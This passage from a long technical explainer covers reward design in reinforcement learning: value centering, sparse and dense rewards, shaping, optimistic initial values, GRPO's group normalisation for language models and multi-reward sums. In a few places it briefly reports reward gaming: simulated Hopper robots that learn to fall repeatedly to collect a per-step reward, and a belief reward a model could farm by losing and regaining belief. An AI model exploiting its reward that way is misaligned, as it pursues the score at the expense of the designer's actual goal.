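SAC's mean gain comes almost entirely from Swimmer, where the gain was 2,273%. Without Swimmer, the mean is 7%. On six Atari games, value-based centering raised performance by an average of 11% for DQN, 22% for SAC and 19% for PPO, although PPO's performance fell 14% on Seaquest.

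Wan and colleagues report the best result among all the settings they tried. They tried 15 combinations of β and γ for centered agents but only two discount factors for ordinary agents. This uneven search may exaggerate the gains from centering, especially the small ones.

Wan and colleagues were surprised that the running average helped DDPG, TD3 and SAC at all, because all three learn off-policy. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) also used a running average with SAC in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*. Their agents performed about as well on never-ending versions of robot tasks as ordinary SAC did on the episodic versions, and were less sensitive to γ near 1.

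The standard Hopper task includes a constant reward of 1 per step until the robot falls, which discourages falling because a fall ends the episode. In the never-ending version, the robot soon starts again after a fall and keeps collecting the constant, and agents learned to dive forward and fall repeatedly. Farrahi and Mahmood therefore removed the constant and added a penalty of 500 for each fall.

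Value-based centering is more complicated with neural networks. An update changes a table entry by exactly ηδ, but it can change a network's estimate by a different amount because many estimates share the same weights. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, therefore update r̄ using the actual change in the network's estimates. On the Atari game Pong, this worked better than using δ, though both versions were stable. On Breakout, they trained related agents that maximise the average reward directly, and updating with δ could make r̄ diverge.

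An agent can also avoid learning the part that all values share by learning only the differences between them. *Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) trains a network to predict V(s₁) − V(s₂) for pairs of states. The target is the difference between the two rewards plus γ times the predicted difference between the next two states, so a constant added to both rewards cancels. Combined with PPO, the method was competitive with standard PPO on 49 Atari games. Those games end, so the result does not show how well the method handles large offsets in tasks that never end.

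### What centering does not repair at high discount factors

Centering removes ρ/(1 − γ) but leaves D(s), which can also grow with γ. In the cycle of three states D hardly changes, because the agent gets round in three steps. Suppose instead that an agent earns 1 per step in one region and 0 in another, and crosses over in either direction with probability 0.001 per step. The difference in value between the regions is then

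1 / (1 − 0.998γ)

which is 83 at γ = 0.99 and 334 at γ = 0.999. The agent needs this difference to choose well, so no method of centering should remove it.

Naik and colleagues found no loss of performance on their small tasks as γ approached 1. On the larger robot tasks, the benefit of centering depended on whether the simulator reset the robot. For a humanoid that is reset after a fall, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced performance by between 42% and 75% without centering and between 3% and 13% with it. For the four-legged robot without resets, centering reduced DDPG's loss from 47% to 10%, but TD3 still lost 66%, SAC 41% and PPO 19%, about as much as without centering.

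Wan and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon added difficulty to tasks the agents had not solved even at γ = 0.99. Centering also made it possible to train at γ = 1, where ordinary values can grow without limit, but performance could also drop there. When DDPG controlled the humanoid and chose when to reset, its performance with centering was 25% lower at γ = 0.999 than at 0.99, and 61% lower at γ = 1.

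## Sparse and dense rewards and the speed of learning

In many tasks, the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero on most steps. A chess program rewarded only for winning gets zero reward after almost every move, and a robot hand that has to put a key in a lock gets zero reward for almost every way of moving. A dense reward is nonzero on most steps, though it may carry little information.

*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates two properties that earlier theory usually treated as one. A reward is spatially sparse if few actions earn much of it. It is temporally sparse if it comes only after a long series of actions, as in chess, so that the agent has to work out which actions led to it. Throwing a single dart at a tiny target is a spatially sparse task with no delay. A long walk that ends with a reward of minus the distance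 from home has a delay but no spatial sparsity, because every endpoint earns an informative reward.

Agents that learn values can partly overcome the problem of delayed rewards. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) explains that a rise in the predicted return acts as a reward for these agents, so they can learn before the task ends. But they must find some reward before they have anything to predict.

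### A model of learning to hit a target

In Vastola and Rajan's model, an agent must reach a target in a space of D dimensions. It chooses M velocities in advance, with random noise in each, and their sum determines where it ends up. The return is a bell-shaped reward centred on the target, minus a small penalty for effort on each step. The width of the bell is 1/√κ, so a large κ makes the reward spatially sparse. The agent learns with REINFORCE, and in the simplest version it learns only the average velocity for each step.

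Learning speed depends on how far the agent's average endpoint is from the target, relative to an effective target size. The square of that size, 1/β, is 1/κ plus the variance of the endpoint due to exploration noise. Noise counts because an agent that scatters its endpoints can hit a target farther away. Let E be the squared distance in units of 1/β. If the effort charge is negligible, E falls at a rate proportional to

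E e^(−E/2)

Close to the target, the exponential factor is near 1 and E shrinks by a steady percentage. Far away, the agent almost never hits and learning nearly stops. The time needed to reduce E from E₀ to ε² is

t = C [ Ei(E₀/2) − Ei(ε²/2) ], with C = (2π/β)^(D/2) / (2ηgβ)

Here η is the learning rate, g sets the size of the reward, and Ei is the exponential integral, which grows roughly as eˣ/x when x is large.

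If training stops at E = 0.01, a tenth of the effective target size, the bracket is Ei(5) − Ei(0.005), or about 45, for an agent that starts at E₀ = 10. For an agent that starts at E₀ = 20, it is Ei(10) − Ei(0.005), or about 2,500. The second agent starts only 41% farther away but takes 56 times as long to train. An agent that starts twice as far away as the first takes about 570,000 times as long. Each extra dimension usually adds to the initial error, so the time also grows exponentially with D.

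Temporal sparsity adds a second phase to learning. The agent first learns to reach the target by an uneven path, and the effort penalty then gradually evens out the velocities until the path is straight. If the target's pull on the endpoint has strength 1 and the effort penalty has strength 0.1, the endpoint error shrinks at a rate of 1.1 and the unevenness at 0.1. The second phase is eleven times slower, but the unevenness still shrinks exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of steps M.

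Part of this result comes from how the model is scaled. Vastola and Rajan keep the noise in the endpoint the same for any M and increase the learning rate in proportion to M. With a fixed learning rate, learning time would grow in proportion to M, which is still mild. A more serious limitation is that the equations follow the average update. A real agent has to estimate that average from individual episodes, and a single return shared among many actions makes the estimate noisy, so the model leaves out what is probably the main way delay slows learning. Its actions are also open-loop, so the agent can't react to anything along the way, and each step has its own parameters. Vastola and Rajan present the model as an exactly solvable setting and don't claim that it explains every environment.

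The formula also makes narrow targets easier to learn than they would be with a fixed top reward, because a larger κ makes the bell taller as well as narrower. If the top reward is fixed and the target is already small compared with the exploration noise, halving the target's width multiplies the learning time by about 2ᴰ, which is 8 in three dimensions and 1,024 in ten.

The results so far assume fixed exploration noise. Vastola and Rajan calculate that the best noise points along the line to the target and keeps the effective target size in that direction equal to the remaining distance. Learning time then grows only with the cube of the initial distance. For the two starting distances, it is about 39 and 102, compared with 45 and 2,500 for an agent with almost no noise. But choosing this noise requires knowing where the target is, and learning time still grows exponentially with D.

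Sometimes the agent produces a similar effect by itself. In the full model, the target's position depends on features that vary between episodes, such as its velocity, and the agent learns a weight for each. Wrong weights scatter its endpoints. If the average endpoint is far from the target, learning at first makes the weights worse along the direction of the error, because scattered endpoints hit the target more often. Once the scatter is as large as the distance to the target, the average endpoint moves closer and the weights can converge. Vastola and Rajan call this an implicit curriculum. It also turns the exponential slowdown into a polynomial one in the limit where features vary so much that the agent learns the weights far faster than the average endpoint, even though the agent has more to learn.

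### When the length of the task does matter

Delayed reward can greatly slow learning if each step adds another way to fail. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, consider tasks with A actions, T steps and exactly one rewarded sequence of actions. If A is even, then for any algorithm there is a task of this kind that takes it at least T(Aᵀ/2 − 1) steps in total to have a 50% chance of finding the best policy. With two actions, that minimum is 5,110 steps for T = 10 and about 10.5 million for T = 20.

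The two results are compatible. In the target model, the agent can make up for a low velocity at one step with a high one at the next, so many sequences end at the target. In the single-sequence task, later actions can't make up for a wrong one, and each added step halves the share of sequences that earn a reward. Added length slows learning in that task because it makes the reward sparser among all possible sequences.

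### Paying at the goal or charging for every step

Suppose an agent has to walk k steps to a goal. In the starting state, the farthest from the goal, the only action leads a step closer. In every other state on the way, one action leads a step closer and two lead a step back. The agent uses Q-learning with a table that starts at zero, and it always takes an action with the highest entry for its current state.

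If the only reward is 1 at the goal, every temporal-difference error is 0 until the first success, so the value table stays at 0 and the agent moves at random. Whitehead proved in 1991 that the expected search time in this case grows exponentially with the depth of the state space if random actions lead away from the goal more often than towards it.

A designer can instead give a reward of −1 for every step. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, describe a version of Q-learning that does this and give a worst case of order n³ steps for n states. Every action the agent has tried has a Q-value of −1 or less, while untried actions still have 0, so the agent prefers untried actions. If it circles in a familiar area, the Q-values there keep falling until it leaves.

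With no discounting and a learning rate of 1, each step changes one table entry from U(s) to −1 + U(s′), where U is the highest entry in a state. If every action leads to a different state, the U of each state on the way is added once and subtracted once when the changes are summed, so it cancels. When the agent reaches the goal, the table therefore sums to exactly minus the number of steps. No entry ever falls below its true value, which is at least −n when there are n states. With at most n different actions in each state, the table has at most n² entries, so its sum can't fall below −n³ and the agent reaches the goal in at most n³ steps.

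| Reward | Steps to first reach a goal 10 steps away | Steps to first reach a goal 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 4,062 on average | 4,194,240 on average |
| −1 per step | at most 181 | at most 666 |
| −1 per step, plus shaping by distance | at most 46 | at most 96 |

The last row adds potential-based shaping, with the negative distance to the goal as the potential. A step toward the goal then gives −1 + 1 = 0 and a step away gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the agent can reject a wrong action after one try.

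Koenig and Simmons describe a row of n states in which any algorithm that starts without knowledge of the environment can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, so no such algorithm can improve on the order of n³ in every task. In other tasks, remembering a map helps a great deal. In one with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while an agent that explores in the same order but takes the shortest known path to each untried action needs at most 3,974.

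The step penalty is dense, but it is the same everywhere, so it gives no information about where the goal is. It works because a table of zeros is optimistic when all true values are negative. At γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 per step with initial values of 0 produces the same behaviour as a reward of 1 at the goal with initial values of 1/0.9, about 1.11, because the two tables always differ only by a constant and a positive factor. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that a designer can make the search tractable by changing either the reward or the initial values.

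These guarantees hold only when actions have deterministic outcomes. If outcomes are random, one unlucky result can push the estimated value of a good action below its true value, and a greedy agent may never try that action again. Lim and DeJong, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a small enough constant learning rate makes this unlikely at any given update. For rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9, a permitted error of 1 and 95% confidence, their condition requires a rate of about 0.00005. At that rate, an initial error takes about 13,000 updates to halve.

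The experiments used 0.05. One task had two end states, one worth 10 that was hard to reach and one worth 1 that was easy to reach. Agents with low initial values soon settled on the easy one and took longer to find the best policy than an agent that acted at random. Optimistic agents found it exponentially faster as the number of states grew. In a task with a single goal, however, agents with low nonzero initial values beat the optimistic ones, whose value estimates had to decrease much more.

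The choice between a goal reward and a step penalty can also affect the objective. Suppose a robot can reach its goal safely in ten steps, or take a two-step shortcut with a 50% chance of falling into a trap it can't escape. At γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 1 makes the safe route worth 0.39 and the shortcut 0.45. A step penalty of 1 makes them worth −6.51 and −5.95, so the robot still takes the shortcut. Without discounting, the step penalties in the trap add up without limit, so the robot takes the safe route. *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) studies this problem for robots near staircases and steep slopes, where arriving matters more than arriving quickly.

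### A quadratic penalty that leaves an error

A dense reward that does depend on the distance to the goal can still have the wrong shape. Engel and Babuška, in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, trained a simulated robot arm with one joint to swing a weight from hanging straight down to horizontal and hold it there. Following common practice in control engineering, they penalised the squares of the errors:

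r = −5 × (angle error)² − 0.1 × (angular velocity)²

The arm quickly learned to swing close to the horizontal but stopped short of it. Over 50 experiments, the average remaining error was 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees. Engel and Babuška did not penalize motor effort, so the agent gained nothing by letting the arm sag.

Squaring makes the penalty for small errors very small. The error of 0.14 adds a penalty of about 0.1 per step, while the starting error of a quarter turn adds 12.3. At γ = 0.99, for example, the discounted penalty for keeping the small error forever is 10, less than that for a single step at the starting angle. Reaching the horizontal exactly required the arm to move faster early on, which added more in velocity penalties than the discounted benefit of a smaller final error. Without discounting, the penalty for the final error would eventually outweigh everything else.

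Engel and Babuška then replaced the squares in the reward with absolute values. The penalty for an error of 0.14 radians became 0.7 per step. If the error persists forever, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is 71, nine times the penalty for one step at the starting angle. The average remaining error fell to 0.045 radians, under 3 degrees. Learning took slightly longer to settle, 142 seconds of practice instead of 136, and early progress was slower.

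| Penalty | Average remaining error (radians) | Rise time of the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.142 | 20 seconds |
| Absolute value | 0.045 | 60 seconds |
| Square root | 0.249 | none given, learning unstable |

The square-root reward penalizes small errors even more heavily, but it performed worst. Some of its runs ended with almost no error, while others oscillated or stopped in the wrong place, and Engel and Babuška did not know why. So a reward that describes the goal more accurately can be harder to learn from.

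### Training on something other than the goal

An agent can learn poorly from a reward that faithfully represents the designer's goal, so the designer may do better with a different one. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced what became known as the optimal reward problem. As in the definition from *MLREF*, the designer looks for the training reward that leads to the best score on a separate fitness function, given how the agent learns and the range of environments it may face. The fitness function itself is one of many candidate rewards.

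The Hungry-Thirsty test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry, but the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness, but in a search through rewards based on hunger and thirst, agents reached higher fitness when their reward also favoured not being thirsty. When fitness is the reward, an agent can learn the value of drinking only from later meals, whereas a separate reward for quenching thirst arrives at once. If that reward were too large compared with the one for eating, the agent would stay by the water.

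The benefit of such a substitution depends on the agent's limits. In the A/B task, an agent that compares only immediate rewards takes A, for a return of 1. If the designer trains it on a reward of 1.8 for taking B, it takes B and earns 1.8 under the original reward. An agent that solves the Bellman equation takes B either way, so the new reward doesn't help it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis develop this idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, where the designer can choose the agent's internal reward to make up for its limitations.

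### When shaping saves data and when it misleads

Whether potential-based shaping saves data depends on the learning algorithm. Shaping changes the return of every complete episode from a given starting state by the same amount. For an agent that learns only from complete returns, such as one trained with REINFORCE, it therefore acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise in the updates but doesn't change their average. In Vastola and Rajan's model, where updates are already averaged, shaping would not shorten the learning time. Q-learning benefits because it updates after each step and can use the shaping reward before the episode ends.

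Laidlaw and colleagues provide a way to predict when rewards make a task easy. They mapped every state and transition in 155 deterministic tasks, taken from Atari games and other standard benchmarks, and checked whether the best action in each state also has the highest value if the agent acts at random afterwards. This was true of every state in 104 tasks, and PPO found the best policy within 5 million steps in 80 of them. PPO succeeded in only 15 of the other 51 tasks.

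For tasks without this property, they calculate how many steps ahead an agent would have to search exhaustively before random play gives a good enough estimate. They call a measure based on this depth the effective horizon, which is different from 1/(1 − γ). Their bound on the data an agent needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon instead of with the full length of the task. They report that the effective horizon predicts the effects of reward shaping.

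However, strictly potential-based shaping can't change this measure, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally under every policy, including random play. To make the right action stand out under random play, an added reward has to change the differences between returns. Such a reward can save far more data than a potential can when an agent learns from complete episodes, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

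A poor potential can mislead even an agent that updates after every step. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent can choose between a route of 4 steps and one of 8. The potential is minus the estimated distance to the goal, and the estimate is correct except in the first state of the short route, where it is 20 instead of 3. With the shaping reward added, entering the short route gives −1 − 20 + 4 = −17, and entering the long one gives −1 − 7 + 4 = −4. A greedy agent that starts with all values at zero, has a learning rate of 1 and tries each route once will then always take the long route. The next step of the short route gives +17, but the agent never returns to the short route, so it never updates the value of entering it. Underestimating the distance is safer, because the agent explores the overrated area, learns that it is worse than estimated and moves on.

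Whitehead studied a more informative source of dense reward, a critic who watches the agent and sometimes rewards a good action or punishes a bad one. The agent stores these judgements separately from its value estimates and adds the two when choosing an action. The expected search time then grows at most linearly with the number of states. If the critic comments on one step in ten instead of every step, the bound is only ten times higher. But the critic has to know which actions are best.

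A designer who doesn't know which intermediate steps to reward can still encourage exploration by adding a bonus for curiosity or lowering all rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tested shifting every reward by the same amount. Their agent controlled a genetic algorithm, which searches for a hidden string of bits by mutating and recombining candidates, and set the number of candidates in each round. Agents trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation, did worse as the strings became longer, which the researchers attributed to too little exploration. With a shift calculated from the rewards the agent had received, double DQN's policies performed about as well as one derived from theory, and training needed far less data than earlier methods for the same problem. PPO failed to find a good policy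 even after extensive tuning.

Double DQN also learned better here without discounting, because episodes differed greatly in length. Since the episodes end, a penalty for each round favours policies that finish in fewer rounds, though these policies may use more candidates in total.

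## Reward scale in the training of language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models, the networks behind chatbots. The model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, a word or part of a word. Usually the model receives a reward only when the answer is complete, so a single number is the feedback on hundreds or thousands of tokens.

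The reward comes from a reward model or an automatic checker. A reward model is a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. An automatic checker compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs tests on code, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

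### The group-normalised advantage

PPO needs a value network to judge whether a reward is better than expected, and training one alongside a large language model is expensive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoids this. The model answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the advantage of an answer with reward R as

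A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

A positive advantage makes every token of the answer more probable, and a negative one makes every token less probable.

Suppose the model gives eight answers and only one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages either.

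The division also removes information about how much the rewards differ. If a reward model scores one answer at 0.501 and the other seven at 0.500, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38. Noise in the scores can therefore produce a full-sized update.

When all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the rate at 44% for Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 maths problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples others. Larger groups also help. A group needs 11 answers at p = 0.5, and 69 at p = 0.05, to give 95% of the average update that a very large group would give.

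### How the division changes the weight of each prompt

Because each prompt has its own standard deviation, the division changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. Liu, Chen and colleagues object that this gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, where nearly all the rewards are the same. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the advantages in a group split seven to one as inflated compared with an evenly split group.

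This is true of the one answer that differs from the rest, but the other seven have small advantages. Bay and Yearick prove that for rewards of 0 and 1, the whole update from a prompt is

σ × (average direction of the correct answers − average direction of the wrong ones)

where σ is the group's standard deviation and an answer's direction is the change in the weights that makes it more probable. Without the division, σ² replaces σ. For a group of eight:

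| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Multiplier with division (σ) | Multiplier without division (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The even split has the largest multiplier with or without the division. Its multiplier is 2.3 times that of a seven-to-one split without the division, and 1.5 times with it.

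The division also changes the objective. With very large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average success rate p. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. If the model can learn to solve every problem every time, both objectives have the same best policy. They can favour different policies when improving on one problem makes the model worse at another. For example, a change that raises one success rate from 1% to 3% and lowers another from 50% to 47% reduces average accuracy but improves the arcsine objective. Bay and Yearick calculate that very easy and very hard problems supply 13.9% of the learning signal on Big-Math without the division and 24.7% with it.

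Small groups limit the effect. With eight answers per group, the factor 1/σ lies between 2 and 3.02, because groups whose answers all receive the same reward drop out. In five training runs with groups of this size, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the factor averaged 2.84 for problems classed as unlearnable and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%.

### Removing the division, and the case for keeping it

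Liu, Chen and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its division by the length of each answer. Dividing by length gives a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens half the penalty per token of one with 500, which favours long wrong answers. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while maintaining accuracy. But it removes both divisions at once, and the length division is the more obvious cause of long answers, so the result is weak evidence against dividing by the standard deviation.

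*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tested that division separately in training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to express uncertainty that matches its actual confidence. Removing the division raised the score by 0.06 on average across tasks.

Without the division, multiplying rewards by ten multiplies advantages by ten, so reward scale can matter again, although the Adam optimiser cancels much of the effect. A designer can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which removes the scale without changing the relative weight of prompts within that batch.

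Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards as a way to adapt the step size. The curvature of the objective limits how large a step is safe. They prove that a prompt's curvature is at most proportional to its reward variance, so steps can be larger on prompts with low variance. Dividing lowers their upper bound on the error after a given number of updates if the standard deviation, which can be at most 0.5, averages less than 0.4 over prompts and training steps.

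The proof assumes a simplified model with exact gradients and no interference between updates for different prompts. In real training runs, Ge and colleagues found little interference at the start but more later. A lower upper bound does not guarantee faster learning, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school maths problems. Dividing by each group's standard deviation made no difference for the first 100 updates. By update 300, it had raised training accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, though the gap later narrowed. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch did worse than dividing by each group's. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems it could already mostly solve, the final differences between the methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

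The extra weight on hard problems may be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The choice to divide by the standard deviation of the rewards therefore depends partly on whether the designer wants the highest average accuracy or more progress on hard problems.

### Why the spread of rewards matters as well as their accuracy

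Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two answers as people do. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which can affect training. Without normalisation, the size of the average policy-gradient update is at most the standard deviation of the rewards times a factor that depends on the model. For rewards of 0 and 1, Ge and colleagues prove a tighter limit in their simplified setting, proportional to the variance p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. This limit is about 25 times lower for a problem the model solves 1% of the time than for one it solves half the time.

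Suppose a language model gives a poor, a fair or a good answer with equal probability, and its policy has one parameter for each answer. An accurate reward model scores the three answers 0, 0.01 and 0.02. A less accurate one scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, so it ranks the fair answer above the good one. On average, the first update raises the parameter for the good answer 27 times as much under the less accurate reward model. If training continues, however, this reward model will lead the policy to prefer the fair answer.

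Razin and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning extremely slow if it gives a language model's answers nearly equal scores. The spread of scores also depends on the language model, so a reward model that separates one model's answers well may hardly separate another's. Group normalisation enlarges small differences, including those caused by noise, but it cannot create a signal when all the scores in a group are equal.

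### Several rewards in one sum

Developers often want answers that are correct, short and in the right format, and give a reward for each. The simplest method adds the rewards and then normalises the sum. Multiplying the whole sum by ten still has no effect, but multiplying one reward by ten changes the advantages, because the reward that varies most within the group dominates them.

For example, suppose correctness earns 0 or 1 and style earns 0 or 10:

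| Answer | Sum of rewards | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, poor style | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Correct, good style | 11 | +1.09 | +2 |
| Wrong, poor style | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |
| Wrong, good style | 10 | +0.90 | 0 |

Training on the summed reward makes the correct answer in poor style less probable and the wrong answer in good style more probable. Only differences in reward within the group affect training, so a style reward of 10 for every answer would cancel out.

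The last column follows the remedy that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose in *GDPO*. This method normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the totals across the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also point out that normalising the sum of the rewards discards useful distinctions. If a group has two answers, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, and one answer earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. With GDPO, its advantage before the final step is twice as large if it earns both.

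*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes another problem: conflicting rewards can nearly cancel when summed. The standard deviation of the sums is then tiny, and dividing by it magnifies whatever differences remain. Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0 for correctness and 0, 0, 1 and 0.9 for brevity. The sums are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, so the last answer gets an advantage of −1.73 because of a difference of 0.1. Normalising each reward separately gives it about −0.11 before the final step.

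Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3% for one with 4 billion, while keeping more answers short. When models learned to use software tools, removing only the division by the standard deviation from GRPO improved correctness as much as GDPO did, but the format reward failed to converge.

When rewards are normalised separately, the designer still has to decide which should matter more. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that a model may concentrate on an easy reward even if the designer gives a harder one more weight. To prevent this, they give the easy reward only when the answer reaches a set score on the harder one.

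Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, report a case in which one reward outweighed another. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs that select items from a catalogue. Some pairs of items earn a bonus or a penalty, and strict rules forbid certain combinations. When the researchers added a reward for beating a simple method, with a bonus that grew with the margin, the share of test problems for which the program returned a selection that obeyed the rules fell from 97.8% to 65.3%. They attribute the drop to the high variance of this reward, which led the model to attempt risky, high-scoring selections that broke the rules.

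### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training objectives consist of the average reward minus a penalty of β times the divergence from the starting model, which serves as the reference policy. Because β is fixed, the reward scale again acts as an inverse temperature.

Group normalisation prevents this only if the designer keeps the penalty outside it. Suppose the designer instead subtracts the penalty from each reward before normalising. A correct answer that is very unlike what the starting model would write gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.5, for a total of −0.5. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 and a penalty of 0.2 totals −0.2, so it gets the positive advantage. If the rewards are ten times larger, the totals are 8.5 and −0.2, and the correct answer gets the positive advantage.

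GRPO normally keeps the penalty separate from the reward, so multiplying all rewards by a constant does not affect the balance between them. But dividing by σ changes that balance from prompt to prompt. In units of the original reward, the penalty has a weight of βσ, which is 0.5β for an evenly split group of eight and 0.33β for a seven-to-one split. In the group with scores of 0.501 and 0.500, the weight is only about 0.0003β, so a negligible difference in reward can pull the model away from its starting point.

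Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that the penalty is useful with a learned reward model, which may be inaccurate for answers unlike those in its training data. An automatic checker does not have this problem, so they dropped the penalty. Massoudi and colleagues also trained without it.

### Two tests of how to scale a reward

GRPO's division cannot correct a poorly chosen scale for one part of the reward. Massoudi and colleagues showed this in an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest the same. They give the quality of the selection a weight of 0.7 in the reward, and count quality as 0 if the selection breaks a rule. They divide the raw quality score by an estimate of the best possible score to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

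The original estimate of the pair bonuses multiplies the average positive bonus by the largest possible number of pairs. The ablation instead adds up that number of the largest bonuses. With bonuses of 20, 10, 5 and 1 and room for three pairs, the estimate rises from 27 to 35. If nothing else contributes, the reward for a selection with a raw score of 18 falls from 0.67 to 0.51.

This change cut the average pass rate from 97.8% to 70.4%. The three runs, which differed only in their random seeds, had pass rates of 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so the average is very uncertain. The pass rate may have fallen because the smaller quality reward weakened the incentive to obey the rules, since a model that broke them lost less reward. Broken rules accounted for 93% of the failures, which is consistent with this explanation, but the successful third run shows that learning was still possible with the new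 estimate.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models to play Twenty Questions, in which the player has to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. A reward for winning arrives only at the end, so they added one after every question:

log(probability of the secret word after the answer) − log(probability before it)

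The probabilities come from the model itself. Before weighting, the belief reward ranged from about −22 to 24, while a win earned 2. A weight of 0.1 worked best, making the largest belief reward 2.4, close to the reward for winning. Training collapsed at weights of 0.5 and above, which make the largest belief reward at least 12.

Auzina and colleagues also compared several ways of limiting the belief reward:

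| Treatment of the belief reward | Result in training |
|---|---|
| Negative values set to 0 | Best and most stable |
| Negative values set to 0, the rest rescaled between minimum and maximum | Slightly worse |
| No normalisation | Noticeably worse |
| Normalisation using an older, slowly updated copy of the model | Noticeably worse |
| Squashing with the tanh function | Noticeably worse |

They explain that without normalisation, or with the older copy, large and often negative values could overwhelm the reward for winning. The tanh function has the opposite fault because it makes large values almost equal, turning belief changes of 3 and 20 into 0.995 and 1.

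If the log probability rises by 2, falls by 2 and rises by 2 again, the original rewards add up to 2, but the clipped rewards, with negative values set to 0, add up to 4. A model could therefore in principle collect reward by losing and regaining the same belief, like the simulated bicycle that rode in circles. Auzina and colleagues also penalised every turn and every repeated question, which discourages this. With the clipped reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model won 24.8% of test games, compared with 16.5% for a model of the same size trained with standard GRPO on whole games. Adding the penalty for moving away from the starting model made no noticeable difference.

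## Which goals a single reward number can express

A designer can choose the scale, offset and timing of a reward only if some reward expresses the goal. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be reduced to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

### Two hypotheses about reward

The reward hypothesis is about the goals a designer can state. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed a different hypothesis, about the abilities an agent acquires. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, summarises it as the idea that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities.

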